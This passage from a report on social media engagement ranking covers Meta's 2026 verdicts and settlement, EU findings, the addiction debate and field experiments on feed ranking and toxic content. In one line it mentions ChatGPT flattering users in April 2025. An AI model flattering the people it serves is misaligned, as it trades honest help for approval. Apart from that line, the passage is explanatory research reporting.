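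The defence also argued that Kaley's ill health had other causes. Her medical records indicated abuse at home, and her therapist never recorded social media as a factor. But the court asked jurors whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" and whether defective design had directly caused her distress, so they didn't have to find that the apps had created her problems. Both companies disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it would appeal. In June a judge refused to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The verdict matters well beyond the $6 million award because around 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending when it was reached.

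The day before, a New Mexico jury had found, on different grounds, that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were, including from child predators. The $375 million penalty is the legal maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. It is therefore not an estimate of harm. The verdict is evidence that Meta concealed risks, but much of it has little to do with ranking posts by engagement.

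In the second half of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. His ruling followed a three-week hearing in May, described in New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He called Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in the state, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. The fund is meant to pay for measures against the harm, and it brought Meta's total liability in the state to $942 million, according to DW.

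A New Mexico judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to the factories' pollution (Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). In economic terms, he was making the company pay for a cost that its accounts had left out. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, or three hours a day, for users under 18. That limit would barely affect a teenager who scrolls for an hour a day. The order set no deadline. Meta said it would appeal and that it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online".

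### The settlement with the states

A third case, which had been expected to produce much more evidence, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Four states, representing a larger group, accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addicted children and of hiding the risks. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit before safety and concentrated on how often and how long people used its products (Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). He also said internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences at far higher rates than Meta admitted publicly (Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). The second claim is more useful because a court can check it against the studies, whereas the first is an insider's interpretation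 of other people's motives.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record. The states' lawyers accused him of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that encourages teenagers to close the app, when very few of them used it. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed treating the use of such reminders as a sign that people are using an app more than they want to. By that measure, Meta could take the low figure as proof that teenagers were happy with their long sessions, though they may equally never have found the setting.

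The trial lasted barely a week. On 26 August Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day, after raising concerns about how Meta was handling legal privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Zuckerberg never testified in Oakland. Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who would have preferred the trial to continue, said Meta had faced "the risk of more damaging internal evidence becoming public" (Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Settlements also affect which company records outsiders get to read, because a company has most reason to settle when its records are damaging.

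The main design terms of Meta's settlement cover users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

| Feature | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps unless a parent lifts the limit |
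| Night use | Block from midnight to 6am unless a parent lifts it |
| Notifications | Off by default from 10pm to 7am and during school hours |
| Long sessions | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use |
| Likes | Teenagers don't see the number of likes on posts |
| Autoplay | Stays on, but teenagers can switch it off |
| Feed | Stays personalised, but teenagers can choose one that isn't |

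Private messages are exempt from the time limits, which makes sense if the worry is endless scrolling rather than talking to friends. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies and how well the features work.

Most of these terms restrict how long teenagers use the apps, and none changes what the default feed selects for during the two hours still allowed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that making the alternative, chronological feed optional was a missed opportunity, because few people change their default settings. She added that a chronological feed is unpopular with users and may not serve them well. She would have preferred a feed built from topics and people that users choose, which amounts to ranking by stated preference.

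AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the full sum for these states at about $17 billion over ten years, or about $18 billion including a separate agreement with Texas. Meta will pay roughly $12.7 billion of this in any case. It owes the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and pay a matching amount themselves. Even the full $18 billion would average $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

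The condition about rivals is relevant to whether competition can correct the problem. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". This argument serves Meta's interests, but if it is right, any company that limits use alone loses users to competitors, so each has reason to wait for the others. A rule that binds all of them removes that reason. If the other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit drops from two hours to one. The condition could also be a way to announce a large payment that may never fall due.

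### The European findings

European regulators have instead acted under the Digital Services Act. In July 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram violates the Act (Moon (2026), in *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). It had reached a similar preliminary conclusion about TikTok in February. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

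The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to reduce them. The Commission therefore has to prove only that the company failed in those duties, not that an app injured a particular person. In a final decision, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that would be about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, nearly seven times what the American settlement can cost it in a year.

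### Whether "addiction" is the right word

The main scientific objection to the American verdicts is that they treat heavy social media use as an addiction, when many experts doubt that it is one. Mike Masnick makes this objection in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), relying on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University.

Nesi describes a dispute among psychologists. Some think compulsive use shares enough features with addiction, such as loss of control and continued use despite harm, to justify the diagnosis. Others answer that the research relies on self-reports, that findings haven't been replicated, and that many heavy users show no serious impairment unless they already had other problems. Nesi thinks "maybe addiction is the right word" for a small number of people who can't stop even though their use is seriously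 damaging their lives, but that it is the wrong word for the vast majority. Masnick concludes that product liability suits and blanket bans are poor remedies, because they burden many people whom social media helps.

The objection weakens the Los Angeles verdict less than Masnick suggests. That jury heard evidence about one woman and had to decide whether compulsive use had harmed her, so she could belong to Nesi's small group. Nesi says that keeping the word for such cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms responsible.

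An app can also seriously harm a few people even if its average effect is zero or positive. Suppose it lowers the wellbeing of 1% of users by 20 points and raises everyone else's by 0.3. Average wellbeing would rise by about 0.1 points, but among 10 million users, 100,000 would have good reason to sue. A company citing the average effect and a plaintiff citing her medical records can therefore both be right.

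Even many successful lawsuits cannot establish how common the harm is, because the people who sue are those who believe an app has hurt them, and lawyers choose their strongest cases for the first trials. A civil verdict also means only that jurors found a claim more likely true than not, based on the evidence the two sides chose to present.

The objection is more serious for Judge Biedscheid's ruling because he made a claim about teenagers across a whole state, which a few severe cases cannot support. The companies have consistently argued that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness, and memos about wanting younger users and testimony about Meta's culture cannot supply the missing evidence.

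Much of the case against engagement optimisation doesn't depend on addiction. Facebook's formula can reward a quarrel over a kind word even if no one is addicted to Facebook, and most of the people who enjoyed ChatGPT's compliments in April 2025 weren't addicted either.

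## Field experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with other feeds

Company records can show what managers knew about a ranking formula, but not how it affected users. Researchers have tested those effects by replacing the feed with another one and comparing what people saw, thought and did. Their experiments provide evidence on whether selecting for engagement increases corrosive content and whether harm follows, which are two steps in the argument against engagement optimisation. The evidence on content is fairly strong, but the evidence on harm depends a good deal on what the researchers measured and for how long.

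### Why researchers assign the feed

If a user's feed is full of furious posts about immigration, the algorithm may be responsible, or the user may simply follow furious people. Comparing the user's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, which lists the newest posts from the accounts they follow, largely separates these explanations because the followed accounts are the same in both.

It is hard to tell how a feed affects people by comparing users who chose different feeds, because those who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that they were older than people on X's default ranked feed, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. If they were also calmer about politics, nobody could tell whether the feed or the person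 explained it. Random assignment solves this problem. With enough people, it gives each group much the same mix of ages, tempers and followed accounts, as well as traits that nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the feed or from chance.

The result still depends on the comparison feed. X's ranked feed reorders posts and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so switching someone to the chronological feed changes both. Such an experiment measures the combined effect of the ranked feed and can't isolate the effect of the weight on replies or any other single part of the formula.

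### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, avoided the problem of unlike groups in another way, by collecting both feeds from each participant at the same time. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) through a site for paid online tasks. A browser extension copied the first ten posts of each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

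The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. For scale, 0.2 standard deviations in adult men's height is about 1.5 centimetres.

| Participants' ratings | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
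| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

The last two rows bear on the objection that a feed merely gives people what they want. Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they preferred political posts that the ranking hadn't picked to those it had. Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that people spent longer on the site with the ranked feed. Users' stated preferences on politics therefore conflicted with the preferences revealed by their behaviour, and politics was also where the ranking added the most anger.

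The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, because they thought pleasant feelings bring users back. But readers reported more of every emotion they were asked about, including both happiness and anger. A company that measured only happiness could have considered the ranking a success.

Participants' own politics may have influenced how angry or hostile they judged a post to be, but the results were similar when Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 label the posts. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, though the main political effects held for users on both the left and the right.

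### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third feed. Each post scored 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The new feed showed the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so posts, with ties broken at random.

This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing attacks on the reader's own side and posts by political opponents. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer insults about Democrats from Republicans, but about as many insults about Republicans from Democrats. Readers' feelings about the two sides were also no better with this feed than with the ranked one.

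When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts that weren't hostile to political opponents, the feed became much less hostile and no longer favoured the reader's own side. Stated preference alone may therefore be a poor goal for ranking political content, because people can sincerely want to read abuse of their opponents.

The experiment was also a hard test of ranking by stated preference, because the third feed could draw on only about twenty posts per person, half of which the engagement ranking had already chosen. People might welcome polite posts from opponents if the pool contained any. A real platform has thousands of posts to choose from but few survey answers, so it would have to predict most people's preferences.

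### Three feeds on Bluesky

Milli and colleagues could observe Twitter's ranking but not change it. Bluesky, a smaller but similar network, lets outsiders write their own ranking software. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built three Bluesky feeds and randomly assigned them to active American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The experiment ran for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election.

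- The engagement feed favoured posts like those a participant had engaged with before, and posts that were popular across Bluesky.
- The chronological feed showed new posts first. It drew on posts from the whole network, not only on accounts that the participant followed.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the engagement feed, then pushed down political posts that were toxic or came from people who post very often. It pushed up constructive ones.

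Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 opened their assigned feed and 1,475 completed the study. Referees for *Nature* reviewed the hypotheses and methods before seeing results, which made it harder for the researchers to select favourable findings afterwards.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports 57.3% more political posts after the election, so the higher figure may describe outrage alone. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political. If the chronological feed had the same share, almost two in five posts in the engagement feed would have been political after the election.

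Part of the toxicity came from strangers. Toxicity peaked at 15.8% of posts from outside a user's network, compared with 10.0% of posts from within it, according to the supplement by Brady and colleagues. A platform could therefore reduce toxicity somewhat by recommending fewer posts from strangers, even if it still ranked by engagement.

### What Bluesky users came to believe

People on the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than people on the chronological feed did. They also thought that others found toxic political posts less acceptable, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Their estimates of acceptability were about five points lower on a 100-point scale, which took them from slightly too high to slightly too low. Brady suggests that toxic posts attract angry replies, from which readers conclude that their network disapproves.

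People's estimates of how common toxic posts were also went in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Before the election, people on the engagement feed saw more toxic posts than people on the chronological feed, but estimated that they made up a smaller share of Bluesky posts, by almost four percentage points. Every group overestimated the share by around 30 percentage points.

By contrast, in four simulated-feed studies with 7,295 participants, engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content (*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*). The results may differ because simulated feeds leave out the angry replies that Brady thinks changed people's minds, or because the studies asked different questions. Either way, the Bluesky results are good evidence that engagement ranking makes other people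 seem more hostile, but they do little to show that it makes hostility seem acceptable.

After the election, people on the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. Brady takes this as a sign that the trade-off between civility and popularity may be overstated. He may be right about enjoyment. Weekly logins didn't differ between the feeds, but everyone had to log in twice a day, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a company would lose users.

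The feeds also had no detectable effect on what participants posted, liked or shared, but few participants engaged with toxic or moralised posts at all, which made any change hard to detect. For most types of content, the researchers could rule out only large effects of the engagement feed, namely a fall in engagement of more than 50% to 70% or a rise of more than 100% to 175%.

### Random posts for a million people in India

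For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2024) worked with a TikTok-like Indian app that has nearly 200 million users. The app replaced personalised recommendations with random posts for one million randomly chosen users, while another four million kept the usual feed. Users had consented through the app's terms of service, so the sample included people who would never volunteer for a study of online hate.

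Kalra counted a post as toxic if it was political, attacked India's Muslim minority, and received a high score from Google software that detects abusive language. The table shows the effects of random posts in the first month.

| | Change with random posts |
|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Rate of sharing the toxic posts viewed | +18% |
| Time on the app | −35% |

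Views of toxic posts fell partly because people used the app less. Users with the normal feed viewed 247 posts in the month, and those with random posts viewed 35 fewer, a fall of 14%. Views of toxic posts fell by 27%, so their share of all views fell by roughly 15% (0.73/0.86 is 0.85). The 15% figure is a better estimate than the 27% of how much the ranking had favoured toxic posts.

The tilt toward toxic posts was concentrated among people who already watched them. The heaviest viewers saw an average of 38 toxic posts a month on the normal feed. When shown random posts instead, they shared 34% fewer toxic posts, but they were likely to leave the app and reported spending more time on other apps. Users with a taste for hateful posts also searched for what the feed had stopped showing them, and they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Using a model fitted to the data,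 Kalra estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% cuts sharing of them by only 0.16%.

This complicates the claim that ranking creates the problem. The algorithm showed more hateful content to users who wanted it, and taking it away didn't remove the demand. Political attitudes were also indistinguishable between the groups in a survey of about 8,000 users. Kalra could rule out even a one-point improvement on an index of progressive views that averaged 14% among users with the normal feed.

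The loss of about five minutes' use per person per day is direct evidence about company incentives, and Kalra concludes that platforms won't diversify their feeds voluntarily. But showing random posts is a drastic remedy, since it removes the cricket clips and recipes a person likes along with the hate. The 35% fall reflects the loss of all personalisation, and removing only toxic posts could cause a far smaller fall. Random selection also spreads toxic posts evenly, so people whose ranked feeds contained none may start to see some. In Kalra's simulations, mixing personalised and diversified posts could reduce the spread of toxic content with less risk of losing users.

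### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

Defenders of ranking have most reason to cite an experiment from the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, and described the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of both platforms. According to Gauthier and colleagues, it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Guess and colleagues measured affective polarisation between two weeks and three months after the switch.

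The later dispute is partly about whether the ranked feed was the normal one. Around the election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking as an emergency measure to limit false claims of voter fraud. Critics pointed out that these changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which was the baseline. An experiment run under those conditions could make the ranking look less harmful than it usually is. This objection is strongest for misinformation, and it doesn't show that the normal ranking would have changed anyone's attitudes.

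A broader criticism is that the researchers depended on the company they were studying. Brady and colleagues point out that Guess's team didn't control how the algorithms worked, so nobody could tell which features had produced the differences in content. Kalra adds that people who agree to join such a study may be less drawn to toxic material than those who don't. Neither objection is enough to dismiss the null result, which fits Kalra's own survey.

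### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The earlier experiment by Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm from the feeds of people who had used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that this answered only part of the question. If the algorithm had already changed whom people followed and what they thought, removing it might not reverse those changes.

X users could choose a ranked or a chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effect of switching in either direction. In July 2023, they recruited American users through the survey company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. X played no part in the study. Of the 4,965 participants who finished, 76% had previously used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

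| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | no effect | no effect |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The ranked feed also made people less favourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

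If the algorithm's effect were reversible, switching it off should have moved opinions by about −0.12. Going by the reported figures, the actual result differs from that by nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain it better. People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

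The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been more persuadable. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other traits, but unmeasured differences, such as personality, could still matter.

The experiment shows that a feed can change opinions and that switching it off may not change them back, but it doesn't show that the pursuit of engagement was the cause. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes, but X's owner, Elon Musk, has political preferences of his own, and the researchers note that the effects may depend on such preferences. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, which is evidence against his preferences being the cause. It is also unclear that the effects were corrosive. Moving towards conservative opinions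 isn't corrosive in itself, any more than moving towards liberal ones would be, and the ranked feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation.

### Why exposure changes more than attitudes

The table describes the ranked feed in each experiment, relative to the feed researchers compared it with.

| | Compared with | Duration | What people saw | What people thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
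| Milli and colleagues | Chronological feed | One sitting | More anger and hostility | Worse feelings about opponents just after reading |
| Brady and colleagues | Chronological feed | 8 weeks | More outrage and politics | Their network seemed more hostile |
| Kalra | Random posts | 1 month | More toxic posts | No detectable difference |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed | Up to 3 months | Different political content | No detectable difference |
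| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Chronological feed | 7 weeks | More conservative and activist posts | More conservative views, same affective polarisation |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading each post, whereas Guess and colleagues asked about the parties in general, weeks or months later. Someone may forget a moment of dislike within hours, and repeated moments needn't add up to lasting dislike. Most adults have also held their feelings about the parties for years, and they hear about politics from relatives and television as well as from one app. They have had less time to form firm opinions about a new event, such as a criminal investigation.

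Lasting effects are also harder to detect because they are smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a simple experiment needs roughly this many people:

people per group = 16/d²

Detecting a rise in anger as large as the 0.47 standard deviations that Milli and colleagues measured takes about 70 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400. A referee of Brady and colleagues' Bluesky study pointed out that small effects need large samples, citing a 2021 Facebook experiment on 17,635 people that estimated effects on affective polarisation of just 0.03 to 0.06. The Bluesky study ended up with about 490 people per feed. Brady and colleagues made participants' own hostility a secondary outcome because small effects are hard to detect. Another referee summarised the results as showing less hostility from participants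 on the chronological feed (peer review file), but the small sample was a reason to treat that finding cautiously.

Small samples don't explain every null result, though. The estimates from X are precise enough to rule out a rise of more than about 0.03 standard deviations in partisanship and affective polarisation when the algorithm was switched on, so the ranked feed had almost no effect over seven weeks on how people felt about the two parties. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that affective polarisation can change within weeks when researchers directly alter how the feed treats partisan hostility.

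Duration also matters because the algorithm can influence a chronological feed over time, as people find many of the accounts they follow through recommendations. If Dana follows ten angry commentators she found through a ranked feed, her chronological feed will contain their angry posts too, and comparing the two feeds will understate the ranking's effect. Milli and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their study, and the results from X show it happening within two months.

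### One person's feed and everyone's

Like a company's A/B tests, even a perfect experiment on individuals would miss harm that reaches everyone. Suppose a person's hostility depends partly on their own feed and partly on the feeds of everybody else, because politicians and commentators write whatever spreads:

hostility = a × (own feed is ranked) + b × (share of all users with ranked feeds)

The first bracket is 1 for someone with a ranked feed and 0 for someone without. The second is the same for both, because they live in the same country and read the same politicians. Comparing the two people therefore gives a, because the b term cancels out. If a were 1 and b were 4 (invented figures), giving a few thousand people a chronological feed would lower their hostility by 1 point, while giving one to everybody would lower it by 5.

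Kalra's experiment changed the feeds of only 0.5% of the app's users, so creators had no reason to make different videos and the two groups didn't affect each other. This made it easier to isolate the effect on individual users. But the same design means the experiment can't show what would happen if the app stopped rewarding hateful videos altogether and creators stopped making them.

The shared effect, b, could also be negative, so critics of the null results can't assume that it is large and positive. A chronological feed puts the newest posts first, so if everyone had one, people who crave attention might post all day. On Bluesky, very frequent posters produced more toxic content than others.

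Evidence on the harm that ranking causes through other people's posts has to come from changes that affect whole populations, such as Facebook's new formula in 2018. Germano and colleagues estimated that affective polarisation in Italy rose by about 0.12 standard deviations, four times the largest rise consistent with the X experiment. The gap could arise because most of the harm comes through other people's posts, or because something else, such as the Italian election, raised the Italian figure.

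## Field experiments that remove hostile posts or change the ranking goal

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of hostile posts. Several teams have therefore changed only one part of the feed. Most used a browser extension, a small program that edits a web page before the user sees it. Researchers don't need the company's permission to do this, but it works only on computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

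### Hiding toxic posts

In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, mostly through Twitter ads. They recorded everyone's normal use for two weeks. For the next six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments from a randomly chosen half of the users if software estimated that more than 30% of people would call the text toxic. The extension removed about 7% of what the sites would otherwise have shown and cut the average toxicity score by 73%.

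The people who rated examples for the software used a definition of "toxic" that included being likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hiding toxic posts lowered use, though it should have raised use if those posts mainly drove people away.

| Effect of hiding toxic posts | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | no clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
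| Ads seen per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%) | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | no clear change |

The mix of topics hardly changed, so a loss of political content doesn't explain the result. The evidence is strongest for Facebook, where the effect on overall engagement is still clear with a more cautious margin of error, but it is only marginal for the three sites combined.

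A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests that curiosity is part of the reason. Participants practised transcribing social media posts and could open the comments underneath, although doing so earned them nothing. Some saw a sentence expressing hatred of Black people, and others saw the same sentence about Mondays. The racist version made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments. They also found it less entertaining and wanted about 60 cents more to transcribe 100 similar posts, on top of roughly $13. This matches the team's model of harmful yet engaging content, although the difference in pay is not statistically significant when participants from a pilot study are excluded. An obscene insult entertained people more than a polite version did and had no effect on the pay they wanted, so "toxic" posts include some that people dislike and some that they enjoy.

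Users read each other's posts, so when they write less toxic posts, others see less toxicity too. A 73% cut in the toxicity people saw reduced the toxicity of what they wrote by 25% to 30%, or by roughly 0.37% for every 1%. If a site made the change for everyone, and ordinary users wrote most of what others read, an initial cut of 1% would lead to a further 0.37%, then 0.14%, and so on, for a total of about 1.6%. Kalra's estimate from India, where 1% less exposure reduced toxic sharing by only 0.16%, would give a total of 1.2%. The two studies measured different behaviour, so the size of this multiplier is uncertain.

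### What it would cost a company

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated the lost advertising revenue at $440 across all users over the six weeks, or about 60 cents each. The amount is small partly because participants saw fewer than nine Facebook ads a day in their browsers to begin with. The percentage matters more to a company. If Facebook showed 27% fewer ads everywhere, it would lose about a quarter of its advertising revenue unless prices rose.

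Ad prices might rise if advertisers valued a cleaner site, but the researchers doubt they would rise much. They point out that Twitter's ad prices fell in 2023, after many brands raised concerns about Elon Musk's takeover, but were higher in 2024 than before he bought the company. This is weak evidence, because ad prices change for many reasons.

Much of the lost time went to competitors. Participants spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three sites and 1.8 more on 38 other social sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. One of the researchers argues in ProMarket that companies may therefore invest too little in moderation. If only one company moderates more strictly, it bears the cost while other sites gain some of its users' time. The shift also supports Meta's argument that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Even a rule for every large platform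 might not stop this, because regulation pushes users towards less regulated spaces, as Rizzi and Stalinski (2025) warn in *Toxic Content and Engagement*.

### An unexpected effect on mental health

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health. They followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, some during the 2024 American election campaign and some outside it, and used an extension to hide toxic posts from part of the sample for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among those users compared with the others, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Mental health didn't change when the extension hid a similar number of random posts instead.

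Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the researchers think this was because the extension cut people off from their friends. Hostile posts from friends and relatives are unpleasant, but people also learn from them what those friends and relatives are doing. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts, and it was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. Participants also rated their own morals less favourably relative to other people's, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

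This is one fairly small study, and its margin of error runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. The 2022 experiment found no clear effect on wellbeing, though only 384 people answered its final survey. The result also applies only to readers. A thread of abuse about immigrants may make someone who enjoys it less lonely without helping the immigrants. The researchers cite evidence that reducing online hate can reduce hate crimes, and they don't conclude that moderation is futile. They suggest labelling toxic posts so that users can decide whether to look, and treating posts from friends more leniently than those from influencers.

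### Moving partisan hostility up or down

A milder remedy is to leave hostile posts in the feed but change their position. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025) tested this on 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. The details here come from an earlier version by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

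A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four counted as hostile. By that standard, about a tenth of what participants normally saw was hostile. After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added ones that matched the user's politics. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News, "We didn't remove anything," citing concerns about censorship.

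| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while reading, 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while reading, 0 to 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Because the researchers changed only the hostile posts, their experiment is better evidence that such posts affect people than any comparison of whole feeds. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. That comparison overstates the result, because they measured warmth the day after a one-week experiment and nobody knows how long the change lasted. The changes in emotion had already disappeared by the final survey.

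It is also odd that adding 23% more hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. Imprecise estimates may explain this. The true gain in warmth from moving posts down could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

Neither change had a statistically significant effect on use, but every difference in likes and reposts was in the direction expected if hostility raises engagement. People liked 4.2% of posts when the extension moved hostile ones down, compared with 5.0% in the control group. A real drop of one-sixth would matter a great deal to a company worried about its revenue, and the experiment was too small to rule one out. However, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, so X's ranking may favour hostility partly because it favours politics.

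### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger and longer trial. They chose three new ranking methods from researchers' entries to a competition and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension applied the five methods to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of randomly chosen groups. The 9,386 participants included a control group.

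Several of the methods use "bridging", which means favouring posts that help people get on across political divides or that both sides would value. One of them scores each post or comment like this:

score = constructive − ½ × divisive − ½ × toxic

The "constructive" rating is the average of six ratings by software, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Divisive" covers features such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and "toxic" covers insults and threats. Suppose someone writes that they disagree with their father about tariffs but understand why he fears for his job. If the post is rated 0.6 for constructive, 0.1 for divisive and 0.1 for toxic, its score is 0.5. A comment that calls the other side traitors, with ratings of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, scores −0.6. The formula leaves out predicted engagement, but it reorders only the 50 or so items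 that the platform's own ranking has already picked.

| What the ranking did | Affective polarisation (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
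| Replaced political posts with ones both parties should value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Added posts from reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

Only the two largest reductions in polarisation were individually statistically significant. The method closest to the usual idea of bridging, which used a language model to estimate what average Democrats and Republicans would both find valuable, had the smallest effect and was the only one that reduced time on X.

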